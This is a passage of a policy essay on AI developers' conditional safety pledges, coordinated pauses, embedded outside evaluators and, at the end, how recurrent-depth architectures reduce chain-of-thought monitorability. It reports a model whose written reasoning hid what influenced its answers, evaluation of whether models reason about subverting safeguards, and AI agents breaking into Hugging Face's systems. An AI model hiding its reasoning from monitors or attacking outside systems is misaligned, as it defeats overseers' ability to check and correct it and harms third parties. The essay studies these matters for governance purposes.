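By May 2025, the exception was much wider. Version 2.2 of the policy let the company lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic argued that its own models would then add little to the total risk, which is close to the excuse it had rejected in 2023. If it did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. The chief executive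 and the official in charge of the policy would propose any such change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic still pledged to pause training any model that became capable enough to need stronger security, until that security was in place. It removed this pledge in February 2026 by rewriting the policy, and did not claim that a rival had triggered the exception. The company has published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, so its power to amend the policy has mattered more than any clause about rivals.

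### Why it dropped the pause pledge

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor reported that a board member preferred more flexible responses rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

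Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it announced the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were also unclear. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for more capable models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND had concluded that the highest of its own security standards, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, could not currently be met and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by choosing easier safeguards for those models, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the pledge.

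Only part of this explanation concerns rivals. A promise from every other developer would not make the tests clearer or bring help from national security agencies. Ambiguous tests would also make a conditional pledge harder to apply, because the signatories would have to agree on when a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's experience also offers some evidence that an unconditional promise can lead rivals to follow. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. It also requires OpenAI to stop developing any model that reaches a "Critical" ability, such as attacking many well-defended computer systems without human help, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But the timing does not prove that Anthropic's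 example caused these policies, and publishing a policy is much easier than pausing for a long time while rivals continue.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise from the start if that was what it meant. The commenter considered the change massive because the old policy read as unconditional. The 2023 text supports this reading. The 2025 version gave more warning, but only to people who read to the end, because the exception was in a footnote.

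### What Anthropic will do alone

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a known biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic will keep at least its current protections, including automated filters and access controls. It expects these protections to meet its industry recommendation too.

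The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends is wider for models that could help a well-funded team invent a new weapon. Anthropic promises to extend its present protections to more kinds of request, but it recommends that even such a team should be unlikely to misuse or steal the model. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends protection against top-tier states and malicious insiders, including the company's own chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and publish its findings. It says it cannot guarantee more by itself.

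The recommendations give developers an unusual incentive to join a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers outside it would need security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers, while members would not have to treat one another as threats. The required security could therefore become cheaper as more developers and states joined. Under most of the pledges in earlier sections, a signatory's burden does not depend on how many others sign.

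*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that the old policy committed Anthropic to some of these industry-wide recommendations regardless. The company now says only that it will "strive to advance" them. Because it no longer promises to meet them, it doesn't need a clause that lets it relax them.

Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but decide to carry on, partly because other companies' systems would be dangerous anyway. If so, its next risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how that comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals played a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. These requirements don't stop Anthropic from going ahead, but they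 make its reasoning easier for outsiders to challenge.

### When a lead obliges Anthropic to wait

Anthropic's promises about competitors are in an appendix it added in February 2026. The two promises that could delay its work apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

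If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it is nine months ahead and considers any lead of less than three months insignificant. The duty would end after a six-month pause, so if the safety problem took a year to solve, Anthropic could resume development six months before it was solved.

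The other promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay its own work as needed until its safety is at least as good as theirs. This is a real conditional commitment, and it tightens Anthropic's rules when rivals are careful. But it has the same weakness as a pledge with a threshold of five out of five, because one careless competitor releases Anthropic from the duty even if all the others have excellent safeguards.

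Neither promise covers the case that worries people most, in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival. Anthropic would then have to carry out its own plan but would have no duty to wait. It clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in such cases, and it states in the policy that it would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic's duty to wait also depends on clear evidence that it leads or strong evidence that its rivals are safe, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. When it is unsure, the duty does not apply. Anthropic also decides when its models count as highly capable. In July 2026, it specified that a model would not count merely because AI tools had made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. If overall progress was steady or slowing, the model would not meet that measure, and the duty to wait would not begin.

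Anthropic's third promise is to make a significant effort to match any safeguard a competitor introduces that is significantly better than its own, if it could copy the safeguard for about the same cost or less. It does not promise to delay anything while it does so. The promise could spread inexpensive improvements through the industry, but a legibility rule that made models much less competitive would be harder to spread this way, because Anthropic could argue that the rule would cost it more than it cost the rival.

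### OpenAI's promise to stay more protective

In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its own safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements (2025)*, a news report on the announcement, lists the four conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the level of risk had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

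OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards to a careless rival's level or below. However, OpenAI does not have to seek regulation, and an outsider could not easily check whether one company's safeguards are "more protective" than another's, because one might have better filters and the other better security. The dispute over which country's climate target was "comparable" at least concerned a single quantity, tonnes of greenhouse gas.

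An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who would decide whether a rival had gone too far would therefore also benefit from relaxing OpenAI's safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the new framework, including of this clause. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, parts of which date to 2023. The company had found that a forthcoming model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

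OpenAI acted without waiting for its rivals. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped some other research until it could meet a tougher security standard. In November, it said that it was pacing its work and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A leading developer can evidently accept some delay alone. But OpenAI was responding to its own models' behaviour, and this is little evidence of whether it would accept a restriction that lasted years and didn't apply to its competitors.

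### Google DeepMind, Meta and the choice of baseline

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls the safety of advanced AI a global public good and warns that some protections lose much of their social value unless all relevant developers adopt them. The company therefore presents these protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Anthropic's policy a year later uses much the same reasoning.

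In principle, this clause also gives Google DeepMind more reason to add protections when other companies do, but "may depend" does not commit it to follow them. The framework does not specify which companies matter or how many must act, so a rival deciding whether to spend money on security could not count on Google DeepMind to match it.

A policy can also depend on rivals through how it measures danger. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's freely available model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. Meta could then loosen its restrictions without invoking a clause about competitors.

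OpenAI and Anthropic compare their models with a fixed point in the past, so a rival's reckless release does not change the comparison. OpenAI's test for dangerous biological help compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023. A company that wants to loosen its rules therefore has to invoke its relaxation clause openly. A pledge about readable reasoning would also benefit from a fixed baseline. If signatories promised to keep their models' reasoning "as readable as the industry average", each decline in the average would weaken the promise.

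### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a very different promise in its 2018 Charter, before it had a commercial product. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise's stated aim is to prevent a late race that leaves no time for safety precautions. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

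This clause is the only policy in the table that offers a careful rival an end to the competition. It also lets a trailing company reduce the danger without the leader having to slow down. The race between two developers would end if both made the promise and agreed on which of them was ahead.

OpenAI and a competitor would probably not agree on whether OpenAI's Charter required it to help. OpenAI would have to conclude that the competitor was both closer to AGI and safe enough to deserve its help, and it would have strong commercial reasons to doubt each point. The Charter names no outside judge. OpenAI has also promised to help only a careful leader, so it could keep racing against a careless one without breaking its promise.

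### The case for conditions and the case against

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while the careful one would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow AI development without help from regulators.

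The argument for tying safety rules to rivals' actions is strongest when a second dangerous model adds little to the harm the first can do. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a particular weapon, a company that blocks the same advice protects few people. The argument is weaker when each system is a separate source of danger. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2 percent chance of building a system that causes a disaster. The total risk is about 9.6 percent, and it falls to about 7.8 percent if one developer stops. Each company could call its own contribution small even though the five together create all of the risk. A model whose reasoning nobody can read is closer to this second case, because its developer would lose the ability to monitor it even if many other unreadable models already existed.

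Anthropic's argument also assumes that the company that stays in the race is more careful than those that would replace it. That may be true of some developers, but any developer can believe it about itself. In July 2026, Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen.

GovAI is concerned that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, although it also sees value in a company being honest about what it can't do alone. The clauses in the table make such weakening more likely, because most of them are triggered more readily by a rival's bad behaviour than by its good behaviour. The 2023 and 2025 clauses from Anthropic and OpenAI all let a company do less when a rival is careless, and none requires it to go beyond its original rules when a rival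 improves. Only Anthropic's 2026 promises and the Charter clearly offer restraint in return for a competitor's caution.

### How two companies could relax in turn

Suppose companies A and B both adopt a clause like OpenAI's. Each may relax its safeguards if the other lacks comparable ones, as long as it remains more protective than the other. Both start with safeguards worth 10 on some scale. Each can see all of its own safeguards but only some of its rival's, so it rates the rival 2 points too low. When a company relaxes its safeguards, it keeps them 1 point above its estimate of the rival's.

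| Step | What the company believes | What it does | Actual safeguards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10, 10 |
| 1 | A thinks B is at 8 | A drops to 9 | 9, 10 |
| 2 | B thinks A is at 7 | B drops to 8 | 9, 8 |
| 3 | A thinks B is at 6 | A drops to 7 | 7, 8 |
| 4 | B thinks A is at 5 | B drops to 6 | 7, 6 |

Both companies now have much weaker safeguards, although neither started with weak ones and both followed their rules in good faith. Each still believes it is the more careful of the two. Whenever one relaxed its safeguards, it could also tell itself that this added little to the overall risk because its rival already seemed worse.

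The slide depends on the size of the error. If the companies had rated each other accurately, neither would have relaxed. If B had really dropped to 8 on its own, A could have gone down to 9, but B would then have seen that A was still more careful and had no excuse to go lower. The requirement to stay more protective therefore works well only when companies can measure each other's safeguards to within a point.

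A fixed minimum would limit the damage. If A and B had each promised never to go below 8, both would have stopped there. Anthropic's promise to keep its present protections against biological and chemical weapons is a minimum of this kind, because it applies whatever rivals do.

They could also ask each other for evidence before acting. OpenAI's clause requires rigorous confirmation and a public acknowledgement, but it doesn't require the company to ask its rival for evidence. After step 1, B could respond to A's announcement by showing that its safeguards had been at 10 all along. A would then know that its safeguards were weaker than B's and would have to raise them again to meet OpenAI's condition of staying more protective. But this works only if B is willing to share its evidence and A accepts it.

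## Who has offered to restrain AI development if others do the same?

In June 2026, Anthropic said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals did too, but its written policy does not require it to wait when a careless rival is equally advanced. Protesters, employees and other executives have made or asked for similar offers since 2025, but none has yet led to a signed agreement to slow down. The table starts with the proposals that depend most on what others do.

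| Proposal | What it promises or asks for | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025 | States halt work towards superintelligence | The United States and China both joining |
| Researchers' pledge, proposed in May 2026 | Signatories stop work | Enough colleagues signing at every leading laboratory |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | The company expects to slow or pause | Other leading developers verifiably doing the same |
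| Hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The company's head promises to halt frontier models | The other major companies agreeing to halt too |
| Steps two and three of Dario Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Shared limits on the pace of development | Other companies, then other governments, taking part |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | The US government helps to develop the tools for a slowdown | Nothing, but it binds nobody |
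| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Outside experts get employee-like access | Nothing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | Nothing |

### Anthropic's offer to pause

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is mostly about how quickly Claude, its AI model, was taking over the work of building its successors. Near the end, the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. A writer in Lawfare took this to mean that a market leader was prepared to halt its most lucrative products. That reading slightly overstates the commitment, because Anthropic said what it expected to do but did not promise to do it.

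The offer also required a reliable way to check that everyone had stopped. None existed, so the offer could not have taken effect even if every rival had accepted it immediately. Anthropic pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that the equipment has many ordinary uses, and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead. It noted that inspection systems for other technologies had taken countries decades to build. It said its research institute would study the problem and "take actions" to help build what a pause would need.

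Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its own offer specifies none of these. The offer also does not name the rivals that would have to join, although Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country. Those presumably include at least one in China, so an agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not be enough. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the proposal as an extremely complex arms control process.

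Anthropic admitted that it could immediately pause development alone, which would be much simpler than a coordinated pause. It argued that this would accomplish much less, because another company would take the lead and the world would be no closer to deciding how fast AI should advance.

No one immediately accepted the offer. OpenAI had argued for a different approach in a report published the day before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By November, Anthropic's chief executive sounded less keen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

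This doesn't strictly contradict the June statement, which was about a temporary pause that everyone joined. But of Amodei's three reasons, only the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if everyone joined. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. A conditional promise can only help a company that prefers joint restraint to an open race. If Amodei would still oppose such a pause for his other two reasons, the behaviour of rivals was not the main obstacle.

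Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on Anthropic's own judgment, not on what rivals do.

### A plan in three steps

A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after Anthropic made its June offer and before its chief executive published his essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he wanted to slow down because of that attack and the growing speed at which AI was helping to build AI. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should halt training. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

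Amodei's plan asks for more cooperation at each step. Each frontier company would first let independent evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps could happen in a different order. Amodei warned that, because of legal obstacles, companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination.

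Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that he also thought OpenAI could address safety without waiting for new laws or an antitrust exemption, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Taken literally, that last remark is an unconditional commitment, but it restricts OpenAI very little because he did not say what would count as reckless.

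The second step soon became a proposal for legislation. In September, Amodei had argued that companies should set standards voluntarily while they waited for laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, he set out five principles for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing at the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow some of this voluntarily and hoped to formalize it over time. A law would bind all American companies at once, so none would have to fear restraining itself before its American rivals did. However, Congress would have to decide whether to pass it, and in the meantime no company has to restrain itself because another has.

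Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, was among the outsiders who disliked the idea of an agreement among the leading companies. He objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would decide how fast the technology should advance, and he did not want companies with shared commercial interests to write the rules under an exemption from competition law. A company left outside a pledge may see it more as a way for the signatories to keep their lead than as a sacrifice.

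### Washington and Beijing

For the international step, Amodei described several possible agreements, from the most feasible to the least. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree that every country would test its models before release, and harder still to cap how fast AI systems improve themselves. A general slowdown or pause would be the most difficult.

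He argued for the speed cap on the grounds that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", while everyone would be much safer. He compared it to Cold War limits on missiles, which reduced the potential destruction but left each side able to deter the other. On this view, a country should care more about its position relative to its rival than about its absolute speed, and a cap that slows both equally leaves that position roughly unchanged.

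This argument is less attractive to the country that is behind. Amodei also wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to protect American models from theft and copying. China would then have to limit its progress while its rival kept the lead and the better hardware. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" and to exclude China from AI governance. That is propaganda, but China would have a reason to refuse such terms even if it shared Amodei's fears. An offer both countries could accept might have to ease some of the export controls, and Amodei opposes easing them.

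American leaders have mostly treated China's likely behaviour as a reason not to stop. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too. He did not say that America would pause if China did. According to Alberto, President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". If Trump sees AI as a race with one winner and expects to win it, he has no reason to make a conditional promise.

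During President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. Amodei welcomed both. Neither measure restricts what anyone may build, but a working channel could help the two countries tell an accident from an attack, and either could use the dialogue to make a conditional offer.

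The MIRI team's draft treaty shows what a complete offer might contain. It would limit the computing power used to train models, forbid some kinds of research and track AI chips to check compliance. The coalition would be open to other countries and would deny chips to any that stayed outside. From these terms, a government could work out what it and its rival would each give up and what would happen to a country that refused to join. But campaigners wrote the draft, and they conceded in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at the University of Oxford, told the Associated Press after Amodei's first essay that the coordination needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

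### Employees and campaigners

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July 2026. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece 2026). The letter's central request, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

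The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not offer to slow down themselves. Axios reported that they acknowledged no laboratory could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter was not simply a staff revolt against managers. OpenAI's involvement may have made the letter easier to sign, and it makes the number of signatures harder to interpret. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 1,134 people had signed by 28 July and that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Since so many chose anonymity for a letter that required nothing of them, a pledge that put their jobs at risk would probably attract far fewer signatures.

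Under a proposal from May 2026, researchers would pledge to stop work once a set number of their colleagues at each leading laboratory had signed. This is an assurance contract between employees instead of companies. If the number were 50 and there were five laboratories, 300 signatures at four of them would have no effect while only 49 people had signed at the fifth. The rule keeps signatories from handing the lead to a rival whose staff carry on, but it also lets the least worried workforce block the pledge by not signing.

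People who fear for their jobs could sign in secret with a trusted intermediary, who would publish the names once every laboratory had reached its required number of signatures. Stopping work would still be a sacrifice, and employers could try to replace those who left, which may be getting easier. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its systems, but that people still chose the research problems. A pledge signed by the few researchers who make those choices might therefore have more effect than one signed by many more engineers.

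Campaigners have also sought conditional promises from the leaders of AI companies. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to press its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Guido Reichstadter, on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, demanded that Anthropic stop unconditionally. Trazzi's request was far easier to grant, because Google DeepMind would not have had to halt anything until its competitors agreed. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined it. Like Anthropic's later statement, this was an opinion about a hypothetical case and did not commit his company to anything.

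### Does a conditional offer cost anything?

The main objection to these offers is that anyone can safely make one when nobody expects the condition to be met. Fortune (2026) considered it unlikely that the leading companies would agree to a coordinated pause, and noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before it raised the idea. The company was valued at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed out the timing. On this view, Anthropic gained a reputation for caution without hurting its business.

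A company that doesn't want to pause may still benefit from offering to do so if its rivals do. Suppose the offer would earn it goodwill worth 5, but it would lose 100 if its rivals accepted, because it would then have to pause or publicly break its word. The offer is worth making if the company thinks the chance of acceptance is below 5 percent. A sincere company would make the same offer, so outsiders can't tell the two apart. If rivals began to accept and the chance rose to 20 percent, the insincere company's expected loss would be 20, more than the goodwill is worth, and it would find a reason to withdraw. An offer is therefore better evidence of willingness when the company repeats it after others have started to agree.

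Vague wording also makes an offer less binding. If a company never says which rivals must act, what they must do or who decides whether they have done it, it can always claim that its condition has not been met and avoid restraint without breaking its word. Anthropic's June statement has this weakness, although the company was open about what was missing.

Defenders of conditional offers argue that an offer shifts the blame to whoever refuses it. If Anthropic is ready to pause and OpenAI isn't, the public knows which company to pressure. But this works only if the offer is specific enough to refuse. OpenAI could reasonably have answered in June that there was nothing to sign. Trump did openly refuse a slowdown, and there is little sign that it embarrassed him.

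The other reply is that an offer shows that the company making it is willing to restrict, which matters in an assurance game, where the only obstacle is the fear of restricting alone. The companies' public positions moved closer together. In early June, OpenAI argued for a different approach from Anthropic's, and by September Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between, and over a thousand employees had signed a letter, so the June offer may have had little to do with the shift.

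If the objection is right that a company gives up almost nothing by making a conditional offer, a company that won't make one must have some other reason. It might prefer racing to joint restraint, or it might worry that people would later hold it to its word. Its lawyers or investors might also have advised against the offer, so silence proves little by itself. But when someone asks a company directly, as Trazzi asked Hassabis, outsiders would often learn more from a refusal than from an agreement.

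### The evaluators who moved in

Anthropic promised, without conditions, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Altman called this a "great idea" and almost immediately promised that OpenAI would do the same. Carrying out the pledges took longer, and both companies at first sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

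On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' fullest published terms differ in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
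|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Promised as ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |

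Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI declines, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the arrangement. One of the project's four questions is whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about how to subvert its safeguards, so the project is directly relevant to readable AI.

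Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, noting that OpenAI would choose which of its staff Apollo could speak to, and that Transluce would have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work there would be less expansive than METR had proposed.

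Anthropic's version also had limits. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Fear of rivals therefore limited what the public could see, even though Anthropic's promise did not mention them. The reason is respectable, since the plan is meant to slow the race, but readers have to take METR's judgement on trust.

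The companies had made two promises about outside scrutiny. On 29 September, after the pledges but before the first evaluators arrived, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls and independent outside assessment, whatever the others did. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its assessors, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which was much stronger. A company with two commitments of different strength can honour the weaker one and claim to have kept its word.

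Still, within about nine weeks of Anthropic moving first, OpenAI had also let outsiders study unreleased models, and neither company had made its promise conditional. Amodei says good practices spread through recruiting. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. That may have helped, but OpenAI was also under political pressure over the Hugging Face attack and had signed the accord by then.

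The bigger reason is probably that the step required little sacrifice. Evaluators take up staff time and might leak secrets, but they don't make a company's models slower or less capable, and they can help it win the trust of customers and regulators. A company might want them even if no rival had any, so the choice looks little like the prisoner's dilemma. Even so, OpenAI matched Anthropic's announcement more fully than it matched the access for evaluators. Anthropic had no way to respond, because it had promised to admit evaluators whatever OpenAI did. A conditional promise would have given it some leverage, but the two companies would first have had to agree on what "employee-like" meant.

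## What would a pledge to keep AI reasoning readable restrict, and what would it cost?

A pledge to keep AI reasoning readable could restrict either how developers build models or which finished models they use. The difference matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that a technique which improved the model's performance also made it reveal less of its "thinking". An anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it, but has not attributed this to recurrent depth.

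### How a loop replaces written reasoning

The blog Astral Codex Ten explains recurrent depth using a model with four layers, though today's leading models probably have around a hundred. Without a loop, information passes through layers 1 to 4 in order, and the model writes a token. To keep working on the problem, the model has to read that token and start again at layer 1.

With recurrent depth, the information goes through layers 2 and 3 three times before moving on to layer 4, so its full route is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The model does eight steps of processing with four layers before it writes anything.

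Now suppose a problem needs 24 steps, each depending on the one before. The ordinary model needs six passes and must write down five intermediate results. The looped model needs three passes and writes down only two. The loop carries information as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can't yet read reliably. A monitor can still read the results the looped model writes down, but there are fewer of them, and the model takes more steps between them.

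In the extreme version, the model would pass its result back to the first layer as numbers, again and again, until it had an answer, and would never have to stop and write. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why developers don't do this. A looped layer applies the same knowledge again, so it helps less than a new layer would. Each loop also uses computing power that could go to writing more tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of it will eventually stop adding loops. And models learn to reason in words from human writing, which contains no examples of long reasoning in numbers. These obstacles are practical, and developers have good commercial reasons to look for ways around them.

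### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model read Astra's chains of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. For most lengths of reasoning, this monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol.

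Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought often left out evidence the monitor needed and were more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote at length, the gap largely closed in some tests but not in others. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra also had much more control than Sol over what it wrote. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol.

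Astra improved on Sol in one respect. It was easier to monitor from its actions and answers alone, partly because in some tests its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. OpenAI also found that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, and gave this as a reason for releasing it. But OpenAI said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

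None of these results identifies the cause. A looped model would probably write less, but so might a more capable model that needs fewer notes. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*). Separating the possible causes would require comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops, which only OpenAI could build.

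Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Astra is unusual. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none publishes all of the recommended indicators. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to measure how much hidden reasoning a design allows, but this helps outsiders only if companies publish their scores. As Astral Codex Ten points out, Anthropic could have built an ordinary model with as many layers as Astra effectively has, and nobody outside the company would have known to complain.

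### The argument over depth

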